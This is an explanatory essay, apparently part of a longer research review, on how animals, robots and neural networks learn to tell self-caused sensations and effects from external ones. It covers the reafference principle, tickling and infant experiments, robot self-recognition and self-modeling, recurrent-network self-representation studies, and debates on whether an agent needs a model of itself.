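A defender of the original claim could reply that the engineer already knows which column of the results contains the commands and which contains the readings. That is true, and a learner without these labels would have to work them out. But this supports only the claim that a learner needs a self/other distinction, not the claim that it must learn the distinction from a sequence.

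The method also works for policies that involve more than one action. The engineer could assign each of the two-step thermostat's eight policies to 25 rooms. Each room would go through two steps, but choosing the best policy from the results would still be a static problem.

But most learners do not have 200 rooms. A thermostat learning from experience has only one, so it has to use different times in place of different rooms. What it did earlier then affects what it observes later. By the equation for the room's temperature, one step of heating adds 2 degrees, of which 1.8 remain after the next step and 0.7 after ten.

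If a coin flip decides each command, this leftover warmth averages out, because the heater is as likely to have been on before an "off" as before an "on". The learner could split its history into pairs of one command and the reading that followed, shuffle the pairs, and still find the 2-degree effect. But to find delayed effects, such as how long the warmth lasts, it has to keep longer stretches of its history in order.

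The order matters more once the thermostat uses what it has learned. Under the 19-degree rule, the heater comes on only when the room is cool, so the readings after "on" start from a lower temperature than the readings after "off", and a comparison of shuffled pairs would make the heater seem weaker than it is. The learner can correct for this only if it has the temperature from before each command. It also needs some variation in its commands, or a reliable equation for how the room cools, because the rule never gives both commands at the same temperature.

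## How do animals, robots and programs detect what they caused?

Animals rarely choose their movements at random, yet many respond differently to changes they caused than to other changes. The best-known explanation is the reafference principle, which Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in 1950.

### The reafference principle

Von Holst pointed out that the same receptors in your skin and joints respond whether you shake a branch or rest your hand on one that the wind is shaking. He called the self-caused part of a sensation reafference and the externally caused part exafference.

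*Disentangling Reafferent Effects by Doing Nothing* (Wilkins and Stathis, 2023) describes an early experiment in which a fly stood inside a cylinder with vertical stripes. When the cylinder turned, the fly turned to compensate, a reflex that helps it stay on course in the wind. When the fly turned by itself in a stationary cylinder, the stripes swept across its eyes in much the same way, but the reflex did not turn it back. Von Holst and Mittelstaedt then rotated the fly's head by 180 degrees, which swapped the positions of its eyes. After that, the fly spun whenever it moved on its own.

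If flies simply switched off the reflex during their own movements, the rotated head would not have made them spin. The result makes sense if the fly subtracts the motion it expects from the motion it sees:

external motion = observed motion − expected motion

Suppose a fly turns 10 degrees to the left. It expects the stripes to move 10 degrees to the right across its eyes, and normally they do, so the difference between the expected and seen motion is zero. If the fly's head is rotated, the stripes appear to move 10 degrees to the left instead. The difference is then 20 degrees to the left, so the fly turns further left to follow the apparent motion, which increases the error.

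Later researchers developed this idea into the comparator model:

1. The motor system issues a command, such as "turn left".
2. A copy of the command, the efference copy, goes to a predictor called a forward model.
3. The forward model predicts the sensation that the movement will cause.
4. A comparator checks this prediction against the sensation that arrives.
5. The animal attributes whatever matches to itself and any remaining difference to the outside world.

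The model separates predicted sensations from unpredicted ones, which is not quite the same as separating self-caused sensations from external ones. Hermann von Helmholtz noticed that the world seems to move when you press gently on your eye, but not when your eye muscles move the eye. You cause the movement both times, but apparently only the commands to the eye muscles produce the right prediction.

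An animal needs only one command and one sensation to judge whether it caused that sensation, provided it can tell which command the sensation belongs to. The delay between the two is an obvious clue.

### Touch that arrives late

*Spatio-temporal prediction modulates the perception of self-produced stimuli* (Blakemore, Frith and Wolpert, 1999) tested whether timing affects how ticklish a self-produced touch feels. Participants moved a robot arm with the left hand, and a second robot reproduced the movement as a stroke on the right palm. They rated these strokes as less ticklish than the same strokes made by the robot without their input.

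The researchers then inserted delays of 0, 100, 200 or 300 milliseconds between the movement and the stroke. *The Cerebellum Contributes to Somatosensory Cortical Activity during Self-Produced Tactile Stimulation* (Blakemore, Wolpert and Frith, 1999) reports that ticklishness ratings rose progressively as the delay increased from 0 to 200 milliseconds. Ratings also rose when the robot rotated the direction of the stroke by up to 90 degrees. In every condition the left hand made the same movement and the right hand felt the same stroke, so a general numbing of touch during movement could not explain the differences.

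People can also learn a new delay. Kilteni, Houborg and Ehrsson (2019), in *Rapid learning and unlearning of predicted sensory delays in self-generated touch*, had 30 people tap a sensor with the right index finger, which triggered a tap on the left index finger. Each person did 500 training trials with no added delay and 500 with a delay of 100 milliseconds. After each type of training, they compared a self-triggered tap of 2 newtons with a second tap of varying force and judged which was stronger. The table shows how much weaker the self-triggered tap felt than a tap that arrived while the right hand was at rest, using the midpoints of the confidence intervals:

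| | Immediate tap | Tap after 100 ms |
|---|---|---|
| After training without a delay | 0.14 newtons weaker | No clear difference |
| After training with a 100 ms delay | 0.06 newtons weaker | 0.08 newtons weaker |

Training with the delay roughly halved the weakening of the immediate tap and created a similar weakening of the delayed one. The shift was only partial, and neither figure in the bottom row differs clearly from zero. In further groups, the effects grew with the number of training trials. In a tickling version with a 150-millisecond delay, another 30 people judged the delayed stroke more ticklish 73% of the time after training without the delay and 65% after training with it.

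Other experiments cast doubt on how precise the prediction is. In *Temporal adaptation of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, Fritz and Zimmermann (2023) found that self-produced touch felt weaker even after a 400-millisecond delay, and in their first two experiments the delay used in training made no difference. In *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression*, people who tickled themselves while someone else was tickling them found the other person's touch less ticklish, which suggests that self-touch inhibits sensation more generally. If both processes operate, a weakened sensation does not prove that the brain predicted that sensation exactly.

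A learner could do all of this without a continuous record. It could work out the usual delay from separate trials in any order, as long as each trial included the time between command and touch. It would need to know the order of the trials only to notice that the delay had changed.

### Infants and their legs

Developmental psychologists have looked for the same ability in infants. Zaadnoordijk, Besold and Hunnius describe several such studies in *A match does not make a sense*. Infants saw their own legs live on one screen, while a second screen beside it showed either a distorted view, such as a mirror image, or another infant's legs. Infants as young as three months looked at the two screens differently.

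Another infant's legs move at different times from the viewer's own, so timing could be enough to tell them apart. A mirror image moves at the same time as the viewer's legs but in the wrong direction, so an infant who notices the difference must be sensitive to direction too.

In a second type of study, researchers tie a ribbon between an infant's limb and a mobile, so that moving the limb moves the mobile. Infants then move more, and several researchers concluded that the infants had learned what they were causing. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues simulated the task and found that a simpler mechanism, with no causal model of the action and its effect, could produce the same increase.

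They proposed looking instead at what happens when the researcher disconnects the ribbon. An infant who expects the mobile to move should be surprised when it doesn't. In a study of brain activity in infants aged three to four and a half months, the group whose recordings showed signs of surprise also briefly moved more before slowing down. The order of events matters here because a still mobile is surprising only to an infant who has already made it move.

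### Robots that look for their own movements

Alexander Stoytchev used timing more directly in a robot that learned the usual delay between its motor commands and visible motion. The robot then identified whatever moved after that delay as its own body.

To see why this can work, suppose a robot's hand always visibly starts moving between 0.4 and 0.6 seconds after a command, and the robot sends commands at random moments, about one every five seconds. An unrelated object that moves at a random moment has roughly a 4% chance of moving within this window, and about a 1 in 16,000 chance of doing so three times in a row. As in the tickling experiments, the robot needs to measure intervals but does not need to remember the trials in order.

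In *Robot self/other distinction*, Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020) had a humanoid robot wave one arm in front of a mirror. They added random pauses to its movements because a robot that sent a command exactly every five seconds could be fooled by a machine with the same rhythm. The robot learned to predict from its joint angles where the moving hand would appear in its camera image. It then added up evidence about whether it was producing the motion it saw. Each accurate prediction raised the probability that the reflection was its own, and surprises lowered it.

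At first the robot could not recognize itself, because it had never seen its hand in a mirror and could not predict the hand's position. After about ten seconds of learning, it identified its reflection correctly in all 100 trials, ten at each of ten positions. It also correctly distinguished itself from a similar robot making the same movements at different times, and from a person who tried to copy it. Lanillos and colleagues expect that the robot would mistake a perfectly synchronized imitator for itself, and they think people would make the same mistake.

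The researchers had already trained a classifier to judge whether motion in the image matched the robot arm's movements. The robot could not pass the mirror test usually given to animals, because it had not learned to connect a touch on its body with the matching place in its reflection. It needed consecutive camera images to detect motion, but its map from joint angles to hand positions came from individual pairs of angles and positions.

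Kahl and Kopp (2018), in *A predictive processing model of perception and action for self-other distinction*, argue that vision can be enough to tell one's own actions from another's, without signals from the joints and muscles. Their model relies partly on other people's actions being less predictable than one's own, especially in their timing. But predictability alone is a poor test, because a ticking clock, which the agent doesn't cause, is easier to predict than the effect of kicking a ball, which it does.

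### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Robots are usually trained to learn a forward model by practising where there are few outside influences. Wilkins and Stathis object to this method. They discuss a two-legged robot that learned to predict its sensations on flat ground. On a slope, its prediction errors helped it keep its balance. But its model included the effect of gravity as if the robot's movements caused it, so the robot would fail on Mars.

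Their solution is to include a "null action", which means doing nothing. A neural network learns to predict how the next observation will differ from the present one after each action, including the null action. Then

external effect = predicted change after doing nothing

self-caused effect = predicted change after the action − predicted change after doing nothing

When the thermostat's room is at 18 degrees and the outdoor air is at 8, the room gains one degree if the heater is on and loses one if it is off. The external effect is therefore −1 degree, and the heater's effect is 1 − (−1) = 2 degrees. A forward model trained only with the heater on would estimate the heater's effect as one degree, because its prediction would include the cooling caused by the weather.

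The calculation has to account for the present situation. Wilkins and Stathis imagine an agent that tries to step into a space that may be occupied. If the space is free half the time, the average effect of the action is half a step, although the agent always moves a full step or not at all.

Wilkins and Stathis tested the method on three simulations. In the first, an agent pushed a cart to balance a pole, and the network separated the effect of the push from that of gravity. In the second, the Atari game *Freeway*, it separated the movement of a chicken crossing a road from the movement of the cars. The third was modelled on experiments with apes on a rotating platform. The agent turned its view while the platform turned it too, and the platform's colour revealed which way it would turn next. The network could recover both effects even when they cancelled out. They show these results in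 graphs and images, and do not measure an improvement over other methods.

This method comes closest to needing only paired trials. It treats each example (an observation, an action and the next observation) separately. Wilkins and Stathis even recommend mixing examples from several copies of the environment, because consecutive examples are too similar for efficient training.

The drawback is that the agent can mistake delayed effects of its own actions for external events. In their simulation, a push changes the cart's velocity immediately but its position only later. By then the method counts the cart's motion as external, although the agent's earlier push caused it. For the thermostat, warmth left over from the previous step would likewise count as part of the environment. Wilkins and Stathis suggest following an action with several null actions to trace its delayed effects, which would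 require longer sequences, but they leave this for future work.

They also assume that nothing hidden influences both the action and its apparent result. The faulty power supply would break this assumption, because a surge caused both the beep and the light.

Wilkins and Stathis's distinction between self-caused and external effects also depends on what counts as doing nothing. Other researchers had objected that inaction has effects too, and Wilkins and Stathis reply that those effects belong to the environment by definition. This works well for a video game, where pressing no button is an obvious baseline, but sometimes the choice of baseline is arbitrary. Suppose an engineer rewires the heater so that it stays on unless the thermostat sends "off". Doing nothing now warms the room, so the heater's two degrees count as external and the self-caused effect of sending "off" is −2. The two actions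 still differ by two degrees, but the rewiring has changed which effects count as self-caused.

### Separating an agent from its surroundings without labels

Some robot-control programs use an outline of the robot in every image to learn faster, but somebody has to supply these outlines. *Ego-Foresight* (Nunes, Dehban and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that finds the robot without them.

In one version, a neural network compresses a few camera images into 2,048 numbers, 32 for the agent and the rest for the scene. A second network takes the 32 agent numbers and the sequence of planned actions and predicts how the agent numbers will change over up to ten steps, while the scene numbers stay fixed. A decoder then draws the future image from both sets, and training reduces the difference between this drawing and the real image. Since only the agent numbers can change, they have to account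 for whatever moves. Because there are so few of them, the network learns to encode what it can predict best from the actions, which is mostly the robot's body.

The network's predictions sometimes include more than the robot's body. When a simulated robot picked up a hammer, the network began to predict the hammer's motion along with the arm's, because the robot's commands now determined both. When the robot opened a door, the network mostly drew the door in its old position, because the door did not move consistently with the robot from one episode to the next.

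Nunes and colleagues added this training to two existing reinforcement-learning programs. It improved the first program on 21 of 26 simulated tasks and made it worse on none. It improved the second on 8 of 10. With the training, the first program also did better overall than a competing program that received the robot's exact outline from the simulator. The extra training slowed the first program by 29% and the second by 18%, measured in simulation steps per second.

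The gains are better established than the reason for them. In the hammer task, Nunes and colleagues compared the parts of the image that depended most on the agent numbers with the robot's true outline. After 500,000 steps, only 18% of the area of these parts lay within the outline, and they covered only 17% of the robot. Nunes and colleagues treat these figures as a rough guide because they depend on the image patch size and the cut-off. Still, the improvement may come partly from having to predict motion at all, rather than from cleanly separating the robot from its surroundings.

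*Ego-Foresight* learns from short clips rather than isolated pairs. The frames and actions within a clip have to be in order, but the program draws the clips at random from stored experience. In tests on one task, predicting further ahead gave no consistent benefit, and even short clips helped. The program needed varied movements to learn what each command did. Once it pursued rewards, its movements became too uniform for this, so the researchers usually started it with a period of random movement.

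### Is a match enough for a sense of agency?

Psychologists use "sense of agency" for the experience of causing something by acting. Many have explained it with the comparator model. For example, *The case for the comparator model* (Carruthers, 2010) defends the idea that this experience arises when the brain detects a match between predicted and actual sensations.

Zaadnoordijk and colleagues argue that a match between prediction and observation can't be enough for a system to experience "my action *a* caused event *e*". For that, the system has to represent that the action was its own and that the action caused the event. A match establishes only that the prediction and the observation are equal, so the system needs a further step to conclude anything about causes.

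Zaadnoordijk and colleagues give the example of a robot that learned to predict the noise of its own motors and filter it out. The robot sorted sounds into two groups, but only its designers understood the groups as "self" and "other". Programming these labels into the robot would not help, because it still would not have worked out why some sounds matched its predictions. They compare the robot to the psychologist Jean Mandler's example of a machine that can sort nuts from bolts without having a concept of either.

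They concede that the comparator model's original theorists may never have meant a match to be enough for a sense of agency, but they criticize experiments on infants and robots that test for a match and then report a sense of agency. Researchers can assume that adults make the missing inference, but they have to show that an infant or a robot makes it.

Lanillos and colleagues reply that their mirror robot has a "double comparator". The first part measures prediction errors, and the second checks whether the motion depends on the robot's actions and accumulates evidence over time. This makes accidental matches less likely to mislead the robot. But it only partly answers the objection, because the researchers designed the second part and decided that a high score means "self".

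The null-action method estimates what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, so it provides information about cause and effect that a match does not. The method still takes for granted which signals are the agent's actions. It also doesn't require the agent to represent itself as the source of those actions, and Wilkins and Stathis say their *Freeway* agent does not recognize its body as a separate thing.

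A different criticism is that the sense of agency may not depend on predictions from motor commands at all. *The experience of agency* cites an experiment in which participants saw another person's hands where their own would normally be. When they heard each movement announced in advance, they felt considerable agency over it, although they had not moved and so had no relevant efference copy.

Schreiner, Neszmélyi and colleagues (2025), in *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency*, tested whether people compare what happens with their prediction or with their goal. In two experiments with 16 people each, participants tried to hit a target on a screen by moving a pen, without seeing their hand or the cursor. The target then turned green for a hit or red for a miss, but the colour was sometimes false. Participants rated how responsible they felt for the colour. The two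 explanations disagree about what should happen after a miss:

| Actual movement | Colour shown | Agency if people compare with their prediction | Agency if people compare with their goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | Green | High | High |
| Hit | Red | Low | Low |
| Miss | Green | Low | High |
| Miss | Red | High | Low |

The ratings followed the goal, in that people felt more responsible for a green target even when they had missed it. Whether they had hit it made little difference. The second experiment included larger misses and gave the same overall result, which makes it harder to defend the comparator by saying that the brain's predictions were too imprecise to detect small misses.

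However, people also tend to take credit for good outcomes, which would produce the same ratings. The question was also about a target's colour rather than a hand's movement, so the comparator could still correctly explain how people recognize their own movements. The experiments do show that people can feel strongly that they caused something while holding a false belief about what they did.

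## When does the distinction become a model of oneself?

A learner can account for the effects of its own actions without keeping a record that it acted. Ye ran small experiments to find out when such a record forms. He counts a state inside a network as a self-representation if it improves the network's predictions, can be read by a linear formula, and lasts without further supervision. His network's self-model was about as small as one can be, since the only fact about itself that it could represent in this way was whether it was acting or had acted recently.

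### A network that alters one of its inputs

The network is a gated recurrent unit, a kind of neural network that carries an internal state from each step to the next. The state consists of 192 numbers and never resets. At every step the network receives four signals, each a mixture of two regular waves with a little noise, and predicts their next values. Its action, a, is a single number. The simulated world adds 2a to the first signal and does not change the other three.

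In some experiments, a fixed formula calculates the action from the network's state. A matched control replaces this action with a random series that has the same average, spread and correlation between successive values. The series disturbs the control's first signal in much the same way, but the network's state does not affect the series.

Ye then removed the disturbance from both networks for 2,000 steps. The network with the real action regained 74.8% of its earlier accuracy, and the control regained 57.2%. He takes this as a sign that the first network had separated its own effects from everything else. The two networks are not perfectly matched, though, because a network can predict an action calculated from its own state more easily than it can predict a random series.

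To measure the separation directly, Ye trains two predictors that read the same state, only one of which also receives the action. Agency gain is the squared error without the action minus the squared error with it. Over five runs, the predictor that received the action had 84% less error on average. This figure means little by itself. If a is +1 or −1 at random, the disturbance 2a has a variance of 4, while the noise has a variance of only 0.0025, so once a predictor has learned the waves, knowing the action removes almost all of the remaining error. Ye accepts that the figure depends on how large the action is compared with the signal, and relies on comparisons between versions of the network.

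His network's way of choosing actions also favoured a large gain. At each step it compared four candidate actions and took the one on which the two predictors disagreed most. When he instead used gradient descent to train the policy to increase the gain or the disagreement, the action became almost constant and the gain disappeared. A predictor can learn the effect of a constant action without receiving the action as input, just as one could learn the effect of the heater under the 19-degree rule.

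### A record of acting now

An earlier version of the study used three signals, and the action took two steps to have its effect. The network alternated between bursts of action and quiet periods, and an extra training signal pushed it to encode whether it was currently acting. With this help, a classifier was 95.3% accurate at telling from the network's state whether it was acting, compared with 91.9% for the control.

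Ye then removed the extra training signal and ran both networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy stayed at 94.9% for the network with the real action, but fell to 53.9% for the control, which is close to guessing. In his explanation, the first network's dynamics maintain the record because the network needs it to predict its input, whereas the control's record decays because it is useless to that network.

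The problem with this explanation is that he froze all the weights for those 5,000 steps. Neither network was learning, so a record could not disappear merely because it had stopped being useful. The control's accuracy must have fallen for some other reason. Its classifier may have been adjusting to the most recent labels throughout training. That would produce high scores within each long burst or quiet period even if the state held no lasting record, and the scores would collapse once the adjustments stopped. The two networks clearly differed, but the experiment does not show that the difference came from whether the record was useful.

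### A record of having acted

A record of past action is harder to form, because the current input contains no trace of an action once it stops. Ye tested whether a linear classifier could tell from the state that the network had acted within the last 50 steps but was no longer acting. The classifier detected only 12.3% of these cases, even though he had trained the network to encode them. Making the action 50% stronger added 1.9 percentage points. Adding a slow-moving average of the state raised the figure to 34% at most, and a more complex classifier did worse than the linear one.

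He then gave the network one more input, a fading trace of its past actions:

trace(t) = 0.95 × trace(t−1) + 0.05 × |a(t)|

The classifier now found 56.5% of the cases. Ye calls the difference between using an action in prediction and recording it the "encoding gap".

The thermostat shows why a system can use an action to make a prediction without needing to remember it afterward. It can predict the next temperature from the present temperature and command. It does not need the previous command, because any warmth left over from that command is already reflected in the present temperature. In most of Ye's experiments, too, the action changed the signal immediately and had no later effect, so remembering it would not have improved the predictions.

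His evidence for the gap is less direct than the two percentages make it look, because he measured the use of actions and the memory of them in different set-ups. In the memory tests, the actions were random and the network's only predictor did not receive them, so the network could detect an action only from its effect on the first signal. His evidence that a network uses its actions comes from versions in which the state determined the action or a predictor received the action as an input.

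The training method may also explain some of the failure. Recurrent networks usually learn what to remember by a procedure that passes errors back through earlier time steps, and Ye turned this off. He points out that the same training worked once the trace was present. But the trace supplies the memory, so the network no longer had to learn what to remember.

If the action has had a size of 1 for a long time, the trace starts near 1, falls to about half after 14 quiet steps and reaches 0.08 after 50, so checking whether the network acted within the last 50 steps is almost the same as checking whether the trace is above 0.08. The self-state became readable when the experimenter supplied its content, and even then the classifier missed over two-fifths of the cases.

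Ye then links this state to the word "I". He paired the periods just after an action with phrases such as "i moved", and the quiet periods with "the world changed". A classifier told the two apart with a balanced accuracy of 80.1%, compared with 64.4% for a control and 50% for guessing. This confirms that the state carries information about recent action. But Ye chose which phrase went with which period, so the network did not learn by itself that "I" referred to it. Zaadnoordijk and colleagues' objection to the robot that filtered out its own motor noise also applies here, because only the designer understood the labels.

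### Which of the four conditions are necessary?

Ye proposes four conditions that together are sufficient for an explicit self-representation. His own results bear on whether each is also necessary:

| Condition | Main evidence for it | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| A persistent state that never resets | The state formed stable patterns and recovered from disturbances | Untested, because every network had one |
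| A causal loop, in which the state determines the action and the action alters the input | 94.9% retention, against 53.9% for the control | Not for a readable record, which reached 56.5% with random actions |
| A trace of past action as an input | Recall of recent action rose from 12.3% to 56.5% | Not for agency gain, which was the same without it |
| Learning to predict before learning to act | The highest recall, 66.3% | No, since one network that learned both together reached 60.5% |

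He defends the fourth condition most cautiously. When the network learned to predict and to act at the same time, recall was 60.5%, 21.5% or 40.3%, depending on how fast the policy learned. He concludes that learning in stages is more reliable, not that it is the only way. Even this is uncertain, because he reports one representative seed for each result, except in the comparison of methods for choosing actions, which used five random seeds. Another seed might easily reverse the order of 60.5% and 66.3%.

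The claim of sufficiency also applies only to one network with fewer than 100,000 parameters and to very simple signals. Ye tried to extend the work to a two-dimensional grid, where a move shifts everything in view. With random moves, the predictor depended on knowing the action, and its error roughly doubled without it. But learning to choose moves failed in all five versions he tried. In one, the policy settled on moving in nearly the same direction all the time.

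### When the distinction changes behaviour

A record of having acted is not much use unless it affects what the system does next. *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* builds on Ye's code to study this. Its agent faces an action that is rewarding at first but harmful later, and it learns from each event by an amount that depends on three factors between 0 and 1:

lasting change = learning rate × ownership × agency × salience × direction of change

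Ownership is whether the event belongs to the agent, agency is whether the agent caused it, and salience is whether it matters. The agent multiplies these factors, so an event that scores zero on any of them has no effect. If it averaged them instead, an event that met two of the three conditions would still get two-thirds of the credit.

In 40 runs, agency gain was almost the same with this lasting change switched on (0.828) as with it off (0.825). All the agents avoided the harmful action while they could consult their memories of individual events. After the experimenter erased those memories, agents with the lasting change still avoided the harmful action every time, while agents without the change never did.

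The second result was inevitable, because an agent without lasting changes or memories cannot retain what it learned. A better test is the version that kept the lasting change but had its ownership labels shuffled. Its agency gain was also 0.828, and it never avoided the harmful action once its memories were gone. Attributing events correctly therefore mattered for learning. But the agent acquired a preference between actions, which does not require a description of itself.

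### Robots that model their own bodies

Robotics researchers have built much richer self-models than Ye's. In *On the origins of self-modeling*, Kwiatkowski, Hu and colleagues (2022) asked when such a model is worth having. Their model predicts the next state of a robot's body, such as its joint positions and speeds, from the present state and the motor command. Using six simulated robots, they compared training a policy directly with using the same amount of data to train a self-model in which a policy could then practise. With 1,000 samples, the number of ways a robot could move accounted for 90% of the variation in how much the self-model helped. One robot also learned to jump using its self-model, without collecting any new data.

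Six robots are too few to establish a general law, and they differ in more than the number of moving parts. The self-model also depends on the environment, since it predicts how a body moves on a particular floor under a particular gravity, and it would be wrong on ice. In the terms used earlier, it is a world model whose state covers little besides the body. Kwiatkowski and colleagues show that separating such a model from the task can save a lot of data, so it is useful for learning but not necessary.

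A model of the body's shape doesn't need a record of when things happened. Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, trained a model to predict whether the robot's body would occupy a given point in space, and it was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. Hu, Lin and Lipson (2023), in *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, trained a similar model using a single ordinary camera. Their network takes a point and the robot arm's joint angles, and predicts whether the arm occupies that point and whether the camera can see it. The network combines many such predictions into a silhouette of the arm, and training reduces the difference between the predicted and real silhouettes. The arm used the model to follow a spiral and to plan a route around obstacles. When the researchers replaced one of the arm's links with a bent one,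 further training on new images corrected the model.

This is a self-model in the full sense, since it represents the robot's body and the robot uses it to choose movements. It was trained on 10,000 randomly selected pairs of joint angles and images, which could have come in any order. A self-model can therefore form without time-ordered inputs.

The robot did not learn the self/other distinction either. Hu and colleagues painted the arms black and blue, put them in front of a plain background and picked them out by colour. They also calculated a median image to identify the background, which worked because only the arm moved. In a busier room, that step could misclassify other moving things as the robot. *Robust Visual Embodiment* (2025), which tests the same model with clutter and noise, adds steps to clean up the images and pick out the robot. *Robot in the mirror* (2020) reviews earlier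 mirror experiments and likewise describes self-recognition in most of the robots as "largely engineered".

The system that best fits the original argument is the one in *Unifying 3D Representation and Control of Diverse Robots with a Single Camera* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). Twelve cameras filmed each robot for two to three hours while it carried out random commands. From these videos, a network learned how every point in view would move in response to a small change in the command:

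change in a point's position = J × change in the command

The Jacobian, J, is a matrix that differs from point to point. Some of its entries are large for a fingertip, but all of them should be close to zero for a point on the table, because no command moves the table. Nobody specified which motor moved which part, and the robots needed no sensors in their joints. Using the model and one camera, a robotic hand with 16 joints closed into a fist with errors of less than 3 degrees per joint.

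Here, learning what the commands influence and learning a model of the body are the same process, much as premise 4 of the argument suggests. This process requires very little time order, because the network compares images taken before and after a command without needing the history of earlier commands. A program that received another robot's videos and commands would learn the same Jacobians. The Jacobians form a self-model only because the program's own commands go to the body they describe.

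A self-model can also predict images well and still contain errors. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, warn that a model may reproduce a robot's appearance while putting its joints in the wrong places. They therefore located the joints using separate measurements of the arm tip's position. On a real arm, their model's median error in predicting the tip's position was 6.4 millimetres, compared with 11.7 for a calibrated standard model.

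### What stays the same when the task changes

All these researchers set out to build a self-model. Jhunjhunwala, Goldfeder and Lipson (2026), in *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning*, looked for one in a network not designed to have one. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk, then turn on the spot, then hop, and repeated the cycle many times. They trained other robots on only one of these behaviours for the same length of time.

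The researchers grouped neurons that tended to be active together and measured how much each group changed when the robot switched behaviour. In the robots with changing tasks, the largest group was 16.9 percentage points more stable than the rest of the network. In robots that only walked, the largest group was small and much less distinct. Damaging the stable group hurt the learning of the next behaviour more than damaging an equal number of other neurons, and preventing the group from changing did less harm. The same pattern of stability appeared in a six-legged robot and a robotic arm.

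The four-legged robot had the same body in every task, but it also always moved on the same flat floor, with the same friction and gravity. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues call the stable group a minimal "self" on the grounds that the agent is the only thing common to every task, but the stable neurons might represent the floor as much as the legs. Knowledge of the floor would also help with all three behaviours. Researchers could test this by changing the floor and the body separately. Only neurons that stayed stable when the floor changed, but changed when the body did, would be good candidates for a model of the body.

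The experiment also doesn't show that learning tasks in sequence matters, because it compares several tasks in sequence with one task repeated, not with several tasks learned at once. Earlier research had already linked learning several tasks at once to shared representations.

### Does an agent have to know which part of its model is itself?

In all of these systems, engineers had already connected the commands to the right body. An agent that has only a general description of the world may have to make this connection itself. In the comments on *An attempt to dissolve subjective expectation and personal identity* (Kaj_Sotala, 2013), a reader called Giles argued that if a planner is added to a reinforcement learner, the planner's model must label one of its objects as "self", because otherwise the learner could not specify what the planner should optimize. Demski replied that even an agent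 with nothing but a planner needs such a label, because it has to match its sensors and motors with particular ones in the model. An agent that had every physical fact about the universe would therefore still need to know "which bit is you".

Suppose a thermostat has a complete and accurate plan of a house with two identical thermostats. One controls the kitchen heater and the other controls the bedroom heater. The thermostat cannot work out from the plan alone which room will get warmer if it sends "on".

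The opposing view came up in a discussion of an apparent regress described in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness* (adamShimi, 2020). An agent is part of the world, so a perfect model of the world would have to include the agent's model, which would have to include itself, and so on. John Wentworth, who researches how agents form simplified models, agreed that his own world model has to contain a copy of itself. He thought this was manageable because a model can define such a structure briefly and expand only the parts that a particular question requires. adamShimi replied that an agent could leave itself as a black box in its model, without describing what was inside.

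Wentworth accepted this in theory, but said he would still need a "functional self model" of which outputs lead to which inputs. Without one, he could not predict anything his actions might affect. He also wanted to learn from a scan of his own brain, which he could not do if his model excluded his brain.

The two sides are closer than they sound. The thermostat in the house can send "on" and check which room warms up. If the kitchen warms up, the thermostat has learned a link from its output to its input, which is a functional self-model in Wentworth's sense. It can use the same link to identify which of the two thermostats on the plan it is, as Demski requires. Neither step requires a description of its own circuits. The world-model theorems assume this kind of agent, with its actions marked in advance and the mechanism that produces them left unspecified.

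An agent needs more than a black-box model of itself when facts about its insides affect its plans. Suppose the house plan includes a note that the kitchen thermostat's battery will run out on Friday. To prepare by heating the kitchen on Thursday, the thermostat has to recognize that the note is about the device that produces its own commands. Before it had such information, a more detailed self-model would not have changed what it did.

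Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the discussion, denied that an exact model of the world needs an explicit reference to the agent. Suppose the agent runs program A, and its model of the world contains a program A′ that is written differently but always behaves the same way. The model can be exact even if nothing in it labels A′ as the agent. Discovering that A and A′ are equivalent would help the agent work out the consequences of its choices, but it does not have to know this from the start. Nesov and Demski can both be right, because Nesov's point is about what makes a model accurate and Demski's is about what an agent needs in order to act on one. Together, their points suggest that an agent can infer the label instead of having it built in.

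### Does robustness require a self?

Another argument for a self is based on hostile or changing environments, where fixed answers soon go out of date, especially when opponents adapt to them. Thinking takes time and energy, so something must give them up and weigh that loss against the benefit. Living things can do this because their goals, such as keeping the right balance of salts in their cells, ultimately help them survive. On this argument, any agent robust to such environments must actively maintain a self distinct from its environment.

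"Self" here means a process that keeps itself going, and such a process need not represent itself. A bacterium, for example, maintains itself in a changing environment with no evident self-model. So even if the argument is right about robustness, it does not show that a self/other distinction implies a self-model.

It is also doubtful that every robust agent needs to maintain itself. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that picks each option at random with a probability of one third will break even on average against any opponent. A simple device can do this without learning, maintaining itself or modelling anything.

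A self-model becomes useful when a player tries to do better than break even. In rock-paper-scissors, a player might tend to choose rock after losing, and an opponent might learn to respond with paper. A player that models its own habit can anticipate the paper and choose scissors. Similarly, a chess program that decides when to stop searching needs to estimate how much another second of search would improve its move. That estimate is about the program's own workings, but a programmer could supply it as a fixed number.

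According to the argument, an agent that never stops learning also needs something stable to protect what it has already learned. *From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* offers some experimental support for this. Its agents learned eight tasks in turn while events they did not cause interfered. Agents that multiplied ownership, agency and salience still scored 88% on the tasks at the end, while those that averaged the three fell to chance. A rule that screens out events the agent did not cause was likely to do well when those events were the interference. Outside such a test, an animal also has to learn from events it did not cause, such as a rockfall on its usual path, and the rule would prevent that.

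## Who or what decides where the agent ends?

A learner can't tell which events it caused until something determines what counts as the learner. For the thermostat, the engineer drew that boundary in the wiring diagram. The action was the signal "on" or "off", and the heater was part of the environment. The engineer could instead have counted the heater as part of the agent, and then the action would have been the heat.

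Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that choices like this affect every test of whether a system is an agent. They split Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four, and claim that each requires a commitment from whoever applies it. The four commitments together make up a reference frame. For the thermostat, they look like this:

| Condition | What the frame has to specify | Example |
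|---|---|---|
| The system has a boundary | What is inside and what is outside | The heater and the thermometer could each be in or out |
| It is the source of its actions | Which causes the model includes | With the engineer in the model, the commands may trace back to the engineer |
| It has a goal | What separates a real goal from a trivial one | A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of doing exactly that |
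| It adapts to its inputs | Which changes in behaviour count | Turning the heater on in the cold is a change, but it also follows one fixed rule |

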